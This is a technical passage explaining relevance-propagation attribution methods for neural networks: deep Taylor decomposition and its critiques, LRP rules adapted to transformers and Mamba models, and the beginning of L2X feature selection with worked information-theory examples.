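and the direction v determines the rule. The z⁺ rule follows if vᵢ is aᵢ for inputs with positive weights and zero for the rest. Moving this way shrinks the inputs that excite the neuron, and leaves those that inhibit it alone, until the neuron switches off. With non-negative activations this happens before any input becomes negative, because once the exciting inputs are gone, nothing is left to make the sum positive. Putting this v into the formula gives aᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ⁺, which is the fraction in the z⁺ rule.

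Other directions give other rules. The table shows three of these rules applied to the example network's second hidden neuron, ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which outputs 1 at (2, 1).

| Direction v | Root | Scores of x₁ and x₂ | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), the exciting input only | (1, 1) | 1 and 0 | z⁺ |
| (1, −1), the weights | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.5 and 0.5 | w² |
| (2, 1), the input itself | (0, 0) | 2 and −1 | basic |

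With a negative bias, the last direction gives the version of the basic rule that omits the bias from the denominator. For the earlier example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (2, 1), the root is (2/3, 1/3).

In a deep network, a hidden neuron's relevance comes from the layers above and no longer equals its output. If the layer above used the z⁺ rule, it has the form Rⱼ = aⱼcⱼ, with

cⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖ⁺Rₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ⁺

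where k runs over the neurons above and i over the neurons in j's own layer. The factor cⱼ also depends on the activations, but Montavon and colleagues argue that this dependence is weak and treat cⱼ as a constant. The relevance is then a constant times a ReLU, the constant cancels, and the derivation above applies again. This argument supports the z⁺ rule in every layer but the first, where the w² or zᴮ rule can take its place. It does not cover composites that use the basic rule near the output.

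Treating cⱼ as constant can change which inputs receive relevance. If the output of the example network uses the z⁺ rule, the first hidden neuron, whose value is x₁ + x₂ = 3, receives the entire relevance of 2. With c fixed at 2/3, x₁ gets 4/3 and x₂ gets 2/3. But that relevance is the network's output, which equals 2x₂ near (2, 1), so an expansion that accounted for this would assign x₁ no relevance.

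### How much freedom the root leaves

Sixt and Landgraf (2022) objected in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* that the theory can justify nearly any explanation. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is exactly linear within each one. The Taylor expansion is reliable only if its root lies in the same region as the input, and they proved that working layer by layer does not enlarge the permitted region.

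They then distinguished two cases. If each root stays fixed when the layer's input changes slightly, the decomposition reduces to the gradient multiplied by x − x̃, plus any relevance remaining at the root. With a root at zero, this is gradient × input, which the theory was supposed to improve on. If the roots move with the input, the rate at which they move enters the formula for the layer below. The theory does not limit that rate, so a suitable choice of roots can produce any scores.

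The neuron ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at input (2, 1) shows how much the scores depend on the choice of root. Every point (c, c) is a root, and it gives x₁ a score of 2 − c and x₂ a score of c − 1. Choosing c = −98 gives scores of 100 and −99. Montavon and colleagues would reject that root because they want the root to be a possible input to the layer and the scores to be non-negative. These conditions restrict c to values from 1 to 2, which still allows any split of the relevance, from all of it going to x₁ to all of it going to x₂. Ideally, they would use the nearest root, c = 1.5, which splits the relevance evenly. But the nearest root among non-negative inputs is hard to find in general, so the z⁺ rule uses c = 1, which is further away.

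The objection holds, though "any explanation" is a slight exaggeration because an input with zero weight always gets zero relevance and the total relevance is fixed. Shapley values follow uniquely from their axioms once the rule for removing inputs is chosen, but no comparable result shows that the z⁺ rule is unique. This removes a reason to trust the rule's heatmaps, though a rule without a derivation could still describe a network well.

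Sixt and Landgraf also tested whether the roots used in practice lie in the same region as the input. They built a small network with three layers of ten neurons, random weights and no positive biases, and drew 1,000 random inputs. For the γ rule with γ = 1, only 38.7 per cent of the roots had the same gradient as the input. Points in different regions can also share a gradient, so the share of roots in the input's region may be even lower. A more serious problem is that 13.85 per cent of the roots produced the same network output as the input, so the difference between the two points cannot explain the output. The network was tiny and untrained, but they needed only one counterexample, and deeper networks tend to have many more regions.

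### Why some rules nearly ignore the later layers

A more practical problem concerns what happens to relevance over many layers. Each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix, and under the z⁺ rule the matrix has no negative entries and its columns sum to 1. A simple case is

M = [[2/3, 1/3], [1/3, 2/3]]

Suppose the explanation for one class starts with all the relevance on the first of two neurons, and the explanation for another class starts with all of it on the second.

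| Layers passed | First class | Second class | Difference in each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/3 and 1/3 | 1/3 and 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 5/9 and 4/9 | 4/9 and 5/9 | 1/9 |
| 5 | 122/243 and 121/243 | 121/243 and 122/243 | 1/243 |

Each layer preserves the total relevance but cuts the difference between the two classes to a third. After five layers their maps are nearly the same, although they started from opposite ends.

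Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, proved a general version of this result. If a sequence of non-negative matrices converges, their product approaches a matrix of rank one, unless the limit of the sequence has a column of zeros or two orthogonal columns. This happens because the columns of a non-negative matrix span a cone, and each further multiplication produces a narrower cone inside the previous one. A rank-one matrix turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector, and programs usually remove the remaining differences in scale by rescaling heatmaps before displaying them. The last layers, which decide between the classes, therefore have almost no effect on the picture.

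Sixt and colleagues tested how far this process gets in real networks, which have a limited number of layers. For each of 200 images, they started the backward pass from five random relevance vectors and measured the cosine similarity between pairs of results, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, nearly all the modified forms of backpropagation they tested reached at least 0.99, including the αβ rule with the popular setting α = 2, β = 1 (in the convention with a minus sign). For α = 1, β = 0, the median exceeded 0.999999 even on a network with six layers.

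The basic rule avoids this convergence because in ReLU networks it equals gradient × input, and gradients come from matrices with entries of both signs. The matrix [[2, −1], [−1, 2]], for example, also has columns that sum to 1, but it triples the difference between the two starting points at every layer. After five layers the scores for the first class are 122 and −121. This growth keeps the classes apart, but it can also turn small differences into noise. Negative entries alone are not enough to prevent convergence, as the result for α = 2 shows. With α = 5 and β = 4, convergence on VGG-16 was weaker, and large enough values prevent it but produce noisy heatmaps.

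DeepLIFT, a related method that propagates differences from a reference input, was the other exception. It tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets each affect the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged as well, which is good evidence that the interaction prevents the collapse.

The usual composite is a partial remedy. Its basic rule in the upper layers preserves the differences between classes, but the αβ rule starts to erase them in the convolutional layers. Convolutions mix only neighbouring positions, which slows the convergence across the picture. On VGG-16, relevance from the upper layers could therefore still brighten or darken whole areas, but not change the detail within them. Such coarse control is enough to separate a cat from a dog beside it, which Kohlbrenner and colleagues found the composite could do. The composite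 did not solve the problem on ResNet-50, because that network ends with a 7 × 7 grid of positions, which a few 3 × 3 filters are enough to mix.

A heatmap can also highlight the right object without depending on the answer it is meant to explain. Samek and colleagues used the rule with α = 1, β = 0 on the model that answers questions about geometric objects, and the heatmaps highlighted the objects each question was about. Sixt and Landgraf trained a similar model to 93.47 per cent accuracy and compared 1,000 heatmaps. The highlights moved when the question changed, but they did not visibly change when the heatmap was computed for a wrong answer. The model combines the question with the image features before its final layers, so the activations already reflect which objects are relevant. The heatmaps showed that information, but not why the model chose "cube" over "sphere".

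### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues had proposed a general test for this kind of failure. If an explanation depends on what a network has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the explanation. They replaced the network's weights with random values in stages, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the heatmaps at each stage with the original. Inception v3, their largest network, required 17 stages. In a companion test, they shuffled the training labels of two sets of small images and trained networks to memorise the shuffled labels with over 95 per cent accuracy. These networks did no better than chance on new images, so their explanations should differ from those of networks trained on the true labels.

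The plain gradient passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as it propagates them backward, failed. Its heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Sixt and colleagues later confirmed that a bug in the code had made these heatmaps look less sensitive than they were, but the method also failed their own test. Sarpong and Commey list failed sanity checks as a typical fault of methods that modify backpropagation.

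Results for gradient × input depended on the measure. The outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, and a rank correlation that ignored the signs of the scores stayed high. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Adebayo and colleagues explained the surviving outline by showing that a fixed picture multiplied by random numbers also stays recognisable. They did not test LRP, but the same explanation applies to its basic rule.

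Sixt and colleagues ran the test on LRP with VGG-16. They measured the similarity of heatmaps with SSIM, an index that compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical. For the converging rules, SSIM stayed close to 1 even after they randomized the weights of some of the convolutional layers. They also compared the intact network's heatmaps for the correct class and a random class. SSIM was again close to 1 for the converging rules, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

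Several of LRP's developers replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022). Using three image classifiers and 1,000 ImageNet pictures, they found that the randomisation test ranked methods very differently from a test that blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions of each picture. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did poorly on the randomisation test but clearly beat the gradient-based methods on the blurring test.

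One reason is that scoring with SSIM favours noisy heatmaps. Its formula contains the covariance of the two heatmaps, which is zero on average if they are unrelated. A method that returned new random numbers each time would therefore get an almost perfect score on the randomisation test. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, so some of their good scores may have the same cause.

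The other reason is that randomising the top of a network leaves much of it intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the layers above cannot make the grass relevant. Strong activations also tend to dominate under random weights. Binder and colleagues derived a formula for the probability that a group of weak activations contributes more to a neuron than a group of strong ones. For two groups of equal size, with the strong activations at least ten times as large, this probability is at most about 3 per cent. Skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged, preserve even more. In ResNet-34, randomising one late convolutional layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful heatmap should have stayed similar too.

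These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their heatmaps change, though Binder and colleagues still accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether randomisation has any effect. But their reply does not address the comparison between classes, which leaves every weight and activation unchanged, so noise cannot explain why the z⁺ rule gives nearly the same heatmap for two classes with different scores. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets such heatmaps more modestly, arguing that they show which information in the input the network used but do not score the inputs.

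### A derivation from optimal transport

In November 2026, Gibaru and Nyiri proposed a different foundation in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*. Optimal transport studies how to move a quantity from sources to destinations as efficiently as possible, and its entropic form can be stated as finding the flow closest to a given reference flow. Here the quantity is relevance, which flows from the output to the inputs.

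The z⁺ rule can be interpreted as a random walk that starts at the output and steps down one layer at a time, choosing each neuron with probability proportional to its positive contribution. An input's relevance is f(x) times the probability that the walk ends there. In the example network, the walk must step to the first hidden neuron, and then reaches x₁ with probability 2/3 and x₂ with probability 1/3. Multiplying by the output of 2 gives relevances of 4/3 and 2/3, as before. This interpretation also makes the rank-one result intuitive, because a random walk's position depends less and less on where it started.

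Gibaru and Nyiri measure the distance between a flow and the reference by relative entropy, which is zero only if the two have the same step probabilities. They prove that LRP is the only flow that conserves relevance and has zero relative entropy to the reference. Using positive contributions as the reference gives the z⁺ rule. Using signed contributions gives the basic rule, once the definition of entropy is extended to negative numbers. The αβ rule also fits the scheme. The proofs cover discontinuous networks, such as those that send each input to only one of several subnetworks.

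The theorem makes the rule unique once the reference is given, but the reference remains a choice. For the classical rules, the reference already specifies the rule. The z⁺ fractions sum to 1 at every neuron, so a flow that follows them already conserves relevance, and the minimisation changes nothing. The theorem therefore does not justify following positive contributions. Deep Taylor decomposition has the same gap in its choice of root, although in the theorem the choice is explicit and the argument does not rely on treating a varying factor as constant.

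The framework is more useful when it leads to new rules. Comparing the flows connection by connection, instead of comparing the probabilities of each step, gives a method called Sinkhorn relevance propagation. The forward contributions do not generally conserve relevance, so an iterative algorithm has to find the closest flow that does. On VGG-16, the method's heatmaps followed the edges and textures that the lower layers detect, so a heatmap can be optimal in this sense without being specific to a class. Another new rule varies α and β from neuron to neuron, so that more active neurons send more of their relevance to the inputs that excite them. It had the highest faithfulness score of the rules tested on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent image classifier.

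Gibaru and Nyiri also proved that the basic rule's scores can jump where a ReLU switches on or off, while the z⁺ rule's scores stay continuous there. The example network showed such a jump when x₂ passed 2. On VGG-16, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to the input changed the basic rule's heatmap by 1.5 per cent, compared with 0.06 to 0.11 per cent for the other rules. All the rules conserved the output up to rounding error, but they differed in the signs of their scores, how much relevance went to the biases and how strongly the heatmap depended on the class.

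## How does relevance pass through a transformer?

The rules described so far divide a neuron's relevance in proportion to aᵢwᵢⱼ, where the weight wᵢⱼ is fixed after training. Transformers, the networks behind nearly all large language models, also contain operations without fixed weights.

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or patches of an image, and represents each one by a vector. Its characteristic component is the attention head, which mixes information between tokens. Trained matrices turn each token's vector into three others, called the query, the key and the value. To update one token, the head multiplies that token's query with the key of every token, which gives one score per token, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits x₁, x₂, … into attention weights

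sᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σₖ exp(xₖ)

which are positive and add up to 1. The head's output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight.

Attention multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values, and both factors in each product depend on the input. The softmax makes each attention weight depend on all the logits. Transformers also normalise their vectors between layers by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which depends on every entry.

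Gradient × input is a natural place to start, since it equals the basic rule in ReLU networks, but here it does not conserve relevance. Take an attention weight of 0.8 and a value of 5, whose product, 4, is the output. The slope is 5 for the weight and 0.8 for the value, so each factor gets a score of 4 and the total doubles to 8. In a normalisation layer, relevance disappears instead. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proved that the inputs together receive only the fraction

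1 − Var / (Var + ε)

of the relevance, where Var is the variance of the inputs and ε a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and the common choice ε = 10⁻⁶, that is about a millionth. The reason is that doubling every input leaves the normalised output unchanged, and the sum of the gradient × input scores measures how the output responds to exactly this kind of proportional change.

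The errors do not cancel out over a whole network. In a transformer that Ali and colleagues trained to recognise handwritten digits, the sum of the gradient × input scores was almost anticorrelated with the output it should have equalled.

### Treating attention weights as constants

Ali and colleagues run the network as usual, but treat the resulting attention weights as constants when they compute the explanation. The head then becomes a linear layer, and the basic rule applies:

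Rᵢ = Σⱼ (pᵢⱼvᵢ / Σₖ pₖⱼvₖ) Rⱼ

Here pᵢⱼ is the weight of token i in the output for token j, and vᵢ is an entry of token i's value. In the example, the value gets all 4 units of relevance and the weight gets none.

They also treat the standard deviation in normalisation layers as a constant, which leaves only the subtraction of the mean, a linear operation. Take the inputs 3 and 1. Their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is 1, so the outputs are 1 and −1. Any two different numbers produce these outputs, with the larger number always giving 1, so the gradient is zero and gradient × input assigns no relevance to either input. With the standard deviation fixed at 1, the first output is 3/2 − 1/2. If this output has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the inputs receive 1.5 and −0.5, which sum to the original relevance of 1.

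With both changes, the scores in Ali and colleagues' tests added up to nearly the network's output. They attribute the small remaining differences to biases in the linear layers.

The idea of ignoring one factor of a product came from LRP for older recurrent networks, in which a gate between 0 and 1 controls how much of a signal passes. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* calls this the signal-take-all rule. Its drawback is that queries and keys receive no relevance, so the explanation shows what a head copied from each token but not why it attended to that token more than others. When a model answers a question about a long passage, the words of the question help determine where in the passage the heads attend, but the rule credits those words only for what their own values contribute.

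### Sending relevance into queries and keys

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) keeps the attention weights as variables, so it needs one rule for products and another for the softmax. The product rule gives each of N factors 1/N of the relevance. In the example, the weight and the value get 2 each.

They derive this rule in two ways. The first uses a Taylor expansion at the actual input, where the term for each factor is its slope times its value. Each term equals the whole product, so rescaling the terms to the correct total gives equal shares. The second uses Shapley values with a zero baseline. The product is 0 unless both factors are present, so the first factor added contributes 0 and the second contributes 4. Averaged over both orders, each factor gets 2.

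The second derivation depends on the baseline, and zero is an odd choice for an attention weight because a softmax never outputs zero. If a head with two tokens had no preference between them, each weight would be 0.5. With a baseline of 0.5 for the weight and zero for the value, the product is 2.5 when only the value is present, and the Shapley values are 0.75 for the weight and 3.25 for the value. If the weight's baseline is its actual 0.8, including the weight doesn't change the product, so the Shapley values are 0 and 4, which is Ali and colleagues' answer. Both methods give Shapley values for the same product, but with different baselines. Neither gives Shapley values for the whole network, since the argument covers only one multiplication at a time.

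An attention head adds up many such products. Achtibat and colleagues first divide the output's relevance among the terms of the sum with the ε rule, then halve each term's share between its two factors. For a weight Aⱼᵢ, which multiplies every entry Vᵢₚ of a value to produce the outputs Oⱼₚ, the result is

R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ AⱼᵢVᵢₚ / (2Oⱼₚ + ε) × R(Oⱼₚ)

Without the factor of 2, the attention weights and the values would each receive the full relevance, doubling the total as before. Some earlier adaptations of LRP to transformers had this fault.

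The weight's share must then pass through the softmax. If weight i has relevance Rᵢ, its logit receives

xᵢ (Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ)

Suppose the logits are 2 and 0, which makes the weights 0.88 and 0.12. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the first logit receives 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24, and the second receives nothing because its value is 0. Neither logit receives the remaining 0.76.

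Each logit is a product of a query and a key, so the product rule applies again. In the example, suppose the weight of 0.8 came from logits of 1.39 and 0, and that the other token's value is zero. Of the 4 units of relevance, 2 go to the value and 2 to the weight. The softmax passes on 0.55 of the weight's 2 units, so the query and the key receive about 0.28 each. The other 1.45 units are left unassigned.

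### Should a softmax absorb relevance?

Achtibat and colleagues justify this loss by comparing it to a bias. If all N logits are zero, the softmax still gives each token a weight of 1/N, so part of every weight does not come from the logits. Products and normalisation layers output zero when their inputs are zero, so Achtibat and colleagues conserve relevance strictly there. Ali and colleagues conserve relevance everywhere except at the biases of linear layers, but in the attention head they do so by sending no relevance into the softmax.

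Other attempts to conserve relevance in the softmax had failed because they were numerically unstable. Some earlier methods passed each weight's relevance directly to its logit, and others spread the bias's share equally over the logits. Both approaches can assign relevance to a logit of zero, and the scores become extremely large when the layer below divides by that logit. When Achtibat and colleagues tried both on the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2, the scores ranged from about −10¹⁵ to 10¹⁵. Scores from AttnLRP and from the method with constant weights stayed between −4 and 4.

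The comparison with a bias justifies absorbing some relevance, but not as much as the rule absorbs. In the example with logits 2 and 0, the first weight would have been 0.5 if both logits were zero. It is 0.88, so the logits account for 0.38 of it, or 43 per cent. The rule passes on only 24 per cent, because it uses the slope of the softmax at the actual logits, which shrinks as a weight approaches 1. If the first logit is 10, the rule passes on only 0.05 per cent. As a head's attention concentrates on one token, less relevance reaches the query and key that caused it to do so.

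The word "absorb" is also misleading if the second weight has the relevance of 1 instead. The first logit then receives 2 × (0 − 0.88) = −1.76. The negative sign makes sense, because raising the first logit lowers the second weight, but the bias has to absorb 2.76 units when there was only 1 to distribute. The scores also depend on an arbitrary offset. Adding 1 to both logits changes neither weight, but with the relevance back on the first weight, the scores change from 0.24 and 0 to 0.36 and −0.12.

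Achtibat and colleagues recognise the problem with flat slopes. They point out that half of the relevance in an attention head still passes through the value. All of it can be lost at a standalone softmax, such as the one at a classifier's output. For that case they suggest raising the temperature, which divides the logits, to make the softmax's outputs more even, but they did not test this.

Their main argument for the rule is that it works better in practice. They gave Llama 2 a Wikipedia passage, asked how high climbers got on Mount Everest in 1922, and attributed the digit 3 in its answer to the input. AttnLRP assigned the most relevance to the correct number in the passage. When attention weights were treated as constant, much of the relevance went to the marker that opens the text and to irrelevant words such as "attracts". This is a single prompt. In larger tests, *A Close Look at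 Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* found AttnLRP more accurate than the constant-weight method on BERT and Llama 3 but less accurate on GPT-2, and could not explain why.

The softmax rule seems to matter least for images. Heatmaps for vision transformers are noisy, so Achtibat and colleagues use the γ rule in their linear layers, though they found this unnecessary for language models. With the γ rule, skipping the softmax makes little difference to faithfulness in standard vision transformers, and they recommend skipping it when speed is important.

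### Both methods as one gradient computation

A program can implement both methods without applying these rules explicitly. It rewrites a few operations so that their gradients change but their outputs stay the same, then computes ordinary gradient × input. Ali and colleagues implemented their rules for attention and normalisation with detach, a command in software such as PyTorch that makes a quantity count as a constant when the program computes gradients. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) extended the idea to AttnLRP and proved for each type of layer that the result is the same as applying the rules explicitly.

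In the table, const(…) marks what the program treats as a constant.

| Operation | Constant attention weights | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | unchanged | unchanged |
| Activation function g(z) | z × const(g(z)/z) | z × const(g(z)/z) |
| Normalisation | (x − mean) / const(standard deviation) | (x − mean) / const(standard deviation) |
| Weight × value | const(weight) × value | ½ × weight × value + const(½ × weight × value) |
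| Softmax | receives no relevance | unchanged |
| Query × key | receives no relevance | ½ × query × key + const(½ × query × key) |

Suppose a weight of 0.8 multiplies a value of 5. Under AttnLRP, the slope for the weight is half of 5, or 2.5, and 2.5 × 0.8 = 2. The slope for the value is half of 0.8, or 0.4, and 0.4 × 5 = 2.

The softmax needs no change because AttnLRP's rule for it is already gradient × input. Write gⱼ for the slope of the network's output with respect to weight j, so that Rⱼ = sⱼgⱼ. The slope of weight j with respect to logit i is sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) if j = i and −sᵢsⱼ otherwise. By the chain rule, the score of logit i is

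xᵢ (sᵢgᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ sⱼgⱼ) = xᵢ (Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ)

This also explains the poor results for decisive heads. The rule uses only the local slope, the weakness Ancona and colleagues criticised in gradient × input.

The shortcut made AttnLRP 1.8 to 2 times as fast as its original software on a small BERT model and 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The shortcut also makes it easy to see which rules a program applies, which is useful because "LRP" has meant different things for transformers too. The earliest transformer implementations used the new rules only in the attention blocks and did not apply LRP to the activation functions in the layers between them.

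### Relevance for positions

Attention by itself ignores token order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would look the same. Transformers therefore add information about each token's position. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier methods lost the relevance that belongs to this information. Their method treats each input as a pair, a token and its position, and gives both parts a score.

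The simplest position encoding adds a position vector P to the token's vector E before the first layer. Bakish and colleagues divide the relevance of the sum with the ε rule, entry by entry. If an entry of E is 3, the matching entry of P is 1 and their sum has a relevance of 4, the token gets 3 and the position gets 1. In three sizes of DeiT, an image classifier, positions received 17, 22 and 9 per cent of the total relevance, which an explanation that reports only the token's part would omit. Ali and colleagues had avoided this loss in their conservation test by explaining the sum of E and P, but this does not separate out the relevance due to position.

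Many recent language models, including Llama, use rotary encoding instead. Every layer rotates each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position, so that the product of a query and a key depends on the distance between their tokens. The rotation is a multiplication by a matrix, and Bakish and colleagues treat that matrix as a factor that receives relevance. Under the product rule, it gets half the relevance of the rotated query and half that of the rotated key. This works with AttnLRP and similar methods, which pass relevance to the queries and keys, but not with the method that treats attention weights as constants.

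Each layer applies the rotation again, so a token collects positional relevance in every layer. Its final score is the sum of all the positive parts of its own relevance and its positional relevance. Bakish and colleagues drop the negative parts so that they can't cancel positional relevance from other layers. As a result, the final scores no longer conserve relevance or show evidence against a prediction. Their proof that the rules themselves conserve relevance assumes that the rest of the method does too, but AttnLRP's softmax rule does not.

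They also offer a small model as proof that the older rules are unfaithful. It uses ALiBi, an encoding that adds a term proportional to the distance between two tokens to their logit. All the query, key and value matrices are zero, and every value equals the same constant b, so the content of the tokens has no effect. The older rules give every token a score of zero, which correctly reflects how much the tokens mattered and misses something only if positions count as inputs. The example also leaves out the softmax. With a softmax, the attention weights would add up to 1 and the output would be b regardless of position, so the older rules would miss nothing.

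Another problem with their rule for ALiBi is that it assigns different shares of relevance to token pairs that ALiBi treats identically. The rule divides the relevance of a distance i − j between the positions i and j in proportion to their size. For tokens at positions 5 and 3, the shares are 2.5 and 1.5 times that relevance in magnitude. For tokens at positions 105 and 103, which are the same distance apart, the shares are 52.5 and 51.5 times.

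The better evidence for including positions comes from experiments. The combined scores beat AttnLRP in most of Bakish and colleagues' tests, and positional relevance alone often did about as well as AttnLRP. In pictures of a snake, a bird and a shark, positional relevance covered the whole animal, while AttnLRP highlighted scattered patches.

### State-space models

The cost of attention grows with the square of the number of tokens, because every token's query meets every token's key. State-space models avoid this by reading the tokens in order and updating a running summary, called the state. At step t, the state hₜ and the output yₜ are

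hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ  and  yₜ = Cₜhₜ

In Mamba, the best-known model of this kind, Aₜ, Bₜ and Cₜ depend on the current token, so each new token can affect whether the model keeps or discards what it has already read.

*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) starts from gradient × input and identifies three places in Mamba where conservation fails. One is the SiLU activation function, which multiplies its input x by σ(x), a number between 0 and 1 that increases with x. At x = 1 the output is 0.73, but gradient × input gives the input a score of 0.93, because it also counts the effect of x on σ. *MambaLRP* treats σ(x) as a constant, which lowers the score to 0.73.

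The second place is the state update, where they treat Aₜ, Bₜ and Cₜ as constants, which makes each step linear. Suppose the old state is 4, Aₜ is 0.5 and the new token adds 1. The new state is 2 + 1 = 3, so if its relevance is 6, the old state gets 4 and the new token gets 2. The token receives no credit for setting Aₜ to 0.5, even though this made the model forget half of its stored state. Treating attention weights as constants causes the same omission, but it may be more serious here because this selective forgetting distinguishes Mamba from earlier state-space models.

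Finally, Mamba multiplies the output of the state-space part by a gate that also depends on the input. Gradient × input doubles the relevance here, as it does for any product of two activations. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues treat half of the product as a constant, which gives the same equal split as AttnLRP. They got worse results when they treated one factor as a constant instead.

MambaLRP therefore ignores one factor in the state update but splits the relevance equally at the gate. Both choices conserve relevance, so conservation can't be used to choose between them. On a language model and an image classifier, MambaLRP's scores added up to roughly the output, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues again explained the remaining gap by biases. The gradient × input scores added up to a value far from the output.

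### Rules for single operations

The original AttnLRP toolbox contains a modified copy of each model family it supports, such as Llama, Gemma and BERT. DynamicLRP, the system from *Always Keep Your Promises* (December 2025), doesn't need these copies because it has rules for 47 elementary operations that these models are built from.

The graph that DynamicLRP follows, which PyTorch builds to compute gradients, stores only the numbers that gradients need. The slope of a + b is 1 for both a and b, so PyTorch keeps neither number, while LRP needs both to divide the relevance between them. DynamicLRP solves this with placeholders that it calls promises. When it reaches an addition, it

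1. sets the relevance aside in a promise and continues down the graph, recording each operation it passes,
2. stops at the first operation whose output it can recover from stored values,
3. repeats the recorded operations forward from there to recover a and b, and
4. divides the relevance and applies the rules for the operations it passed.

Skip connections, which carry a vector past a layer and add it back in later, can cause a deadlock in which one branch waits for a promise while the promise waits for a value beyond that branch. DynamicLRP then searches ahead for the value, out of the usual order. In a standard vision transformer, 224 of the 779 graph operations created promises. DynamicLRP's running time grows no faster with graph size than that of an ordinary backward pass. On that model, it produced 9.7 explanations per second, against 6.0 for the AttnLRP toolbox, but needed 1.6 gigabytes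 of memory instead of 0.96.

DynamicLRP had rules for 31,440 of the 31,465 operations (99.92 per cent) in 15 text, image and audio models, without any model-specific code. Of the 25 operations without a rule, 24 were a variant of a splitting operation in Mamba.

For the sum a + b, *Always Keep Your Promises* proposes dividing the relevance in proportion to the absolute values of a and b. Bach and colleagues rejected this split because it ignores the signs of the contributions. Transformers perform such an addition at every skip connection, so a layer that counteracts the prediction could appear to support it. The advantage of the rule is that its denominator, |a| + |b|, is close to zero only when both numbers are.

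Users also still have to choose rules for each model. To match AttnLRP on the vision transformer, the developers used the γ rule with γ = 130 for convolutions and γ = 0.001 for linear layers, and skipped the softmax. They showed that DynamicLRP can process Mamba, but not that its explanations of Mamba are faithful, because none of the four models in their faithfulness tests was a state-space model.

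## How does L2X learn which inputs matter?

L2X learns from many examples which inputs are enough to predict a network's outputs. It therefore needs only those outputs from the network, whereas LRP needs a propagation rule for every operation inside it. For each example, a trained network called the selector picks k inputs, which can differ from one example to the next. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) called this task instance-wise feature selection. Training the selector to pick the most informative inputs requires a measure of information.

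### Measuring information in bits

Suppose a model approves a loan only if the applicant has a steady income and no unpaid debts. Half of applicants meet each condition, and the two conditions are independent, so the model approves a quarter of applicants.

The entropy H(Y) measures how uncertain the decision Y is before we know anything about the applicant:

H(Y) = Σ p(y) log₂(1/p(y))

An approval has a probability of 1/4, which gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and a rejection has a probability of 3/4, which gives log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits. The entropy is the average of these weighted by probability, 0.811 bits. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* explains that entropy is also approximately the smallest average number of bits a code needs to transmit the outcomes. An efficient code uses about log₂(1/p) bits for an outcome of probability p, so common outcomes get shorter messages than rare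 ones.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the cost of designing the code for the wrong probabilities. If the outcomes follow P but the code was designed for Q, the average message is longer by

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(y) log₂(p(y)/q(y))

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if P and Q are the same. For example, the model approves half of the applicants with a steady income. A code designed for all applicants would use an average of (2 + 0.415)/2 = 1.21 bits for each of these decisions, while a code designed for an even split would use 1 bit. The divergence is therefore 0.21 bits.

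The mutual information I(X; Y) is the amount by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y on average. Suppose we learn whether an applicant has a steady income. Half the time the answer is no, so rejection is certain and the remaining entropy is zero. The other half of the time, 1 bit remains. The average remaining entropy is 0.5 bits, so income provides 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits of information about the decision.

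### The best inputs for each example

L2X looks for the selector that maximises

I(X_S; Y)

where S is the set of k inputs that it picks for an example, X_S holds their values and Y is the model's own output. The true labels play no part, so the method applies to wrong predictions as well as right ones.

Chen and colleagues proved that this goal breaks up into a separate problem for each example. Their Theorem 1 states that the best set for an input x is the one that minimises

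E[log 1/P(Y | x_S)]

Here P(Y | x_S) is the distribution of the model's output over all examples that share the values x_S, and the average is over the model's output for the full input x. In coding theory terms, a sender who knows the whole input sends the model's output to a receiver who knows only the k chosen values, using an agreed code suited to those values. The best k inputs make the message shortest on average.

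For the loan model with k = 1, the message lengths are as follows.

| Steady income | Unpaid debts | Decision | Bits if the receiver knows the income | Bits if the receiver knows the debts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | approve | 1 | 1 |
| yes | yes | reject | 1 | 0 |
| no | no | reject | 0 | 1 |
| no | yes | reject | 0 | 0 |

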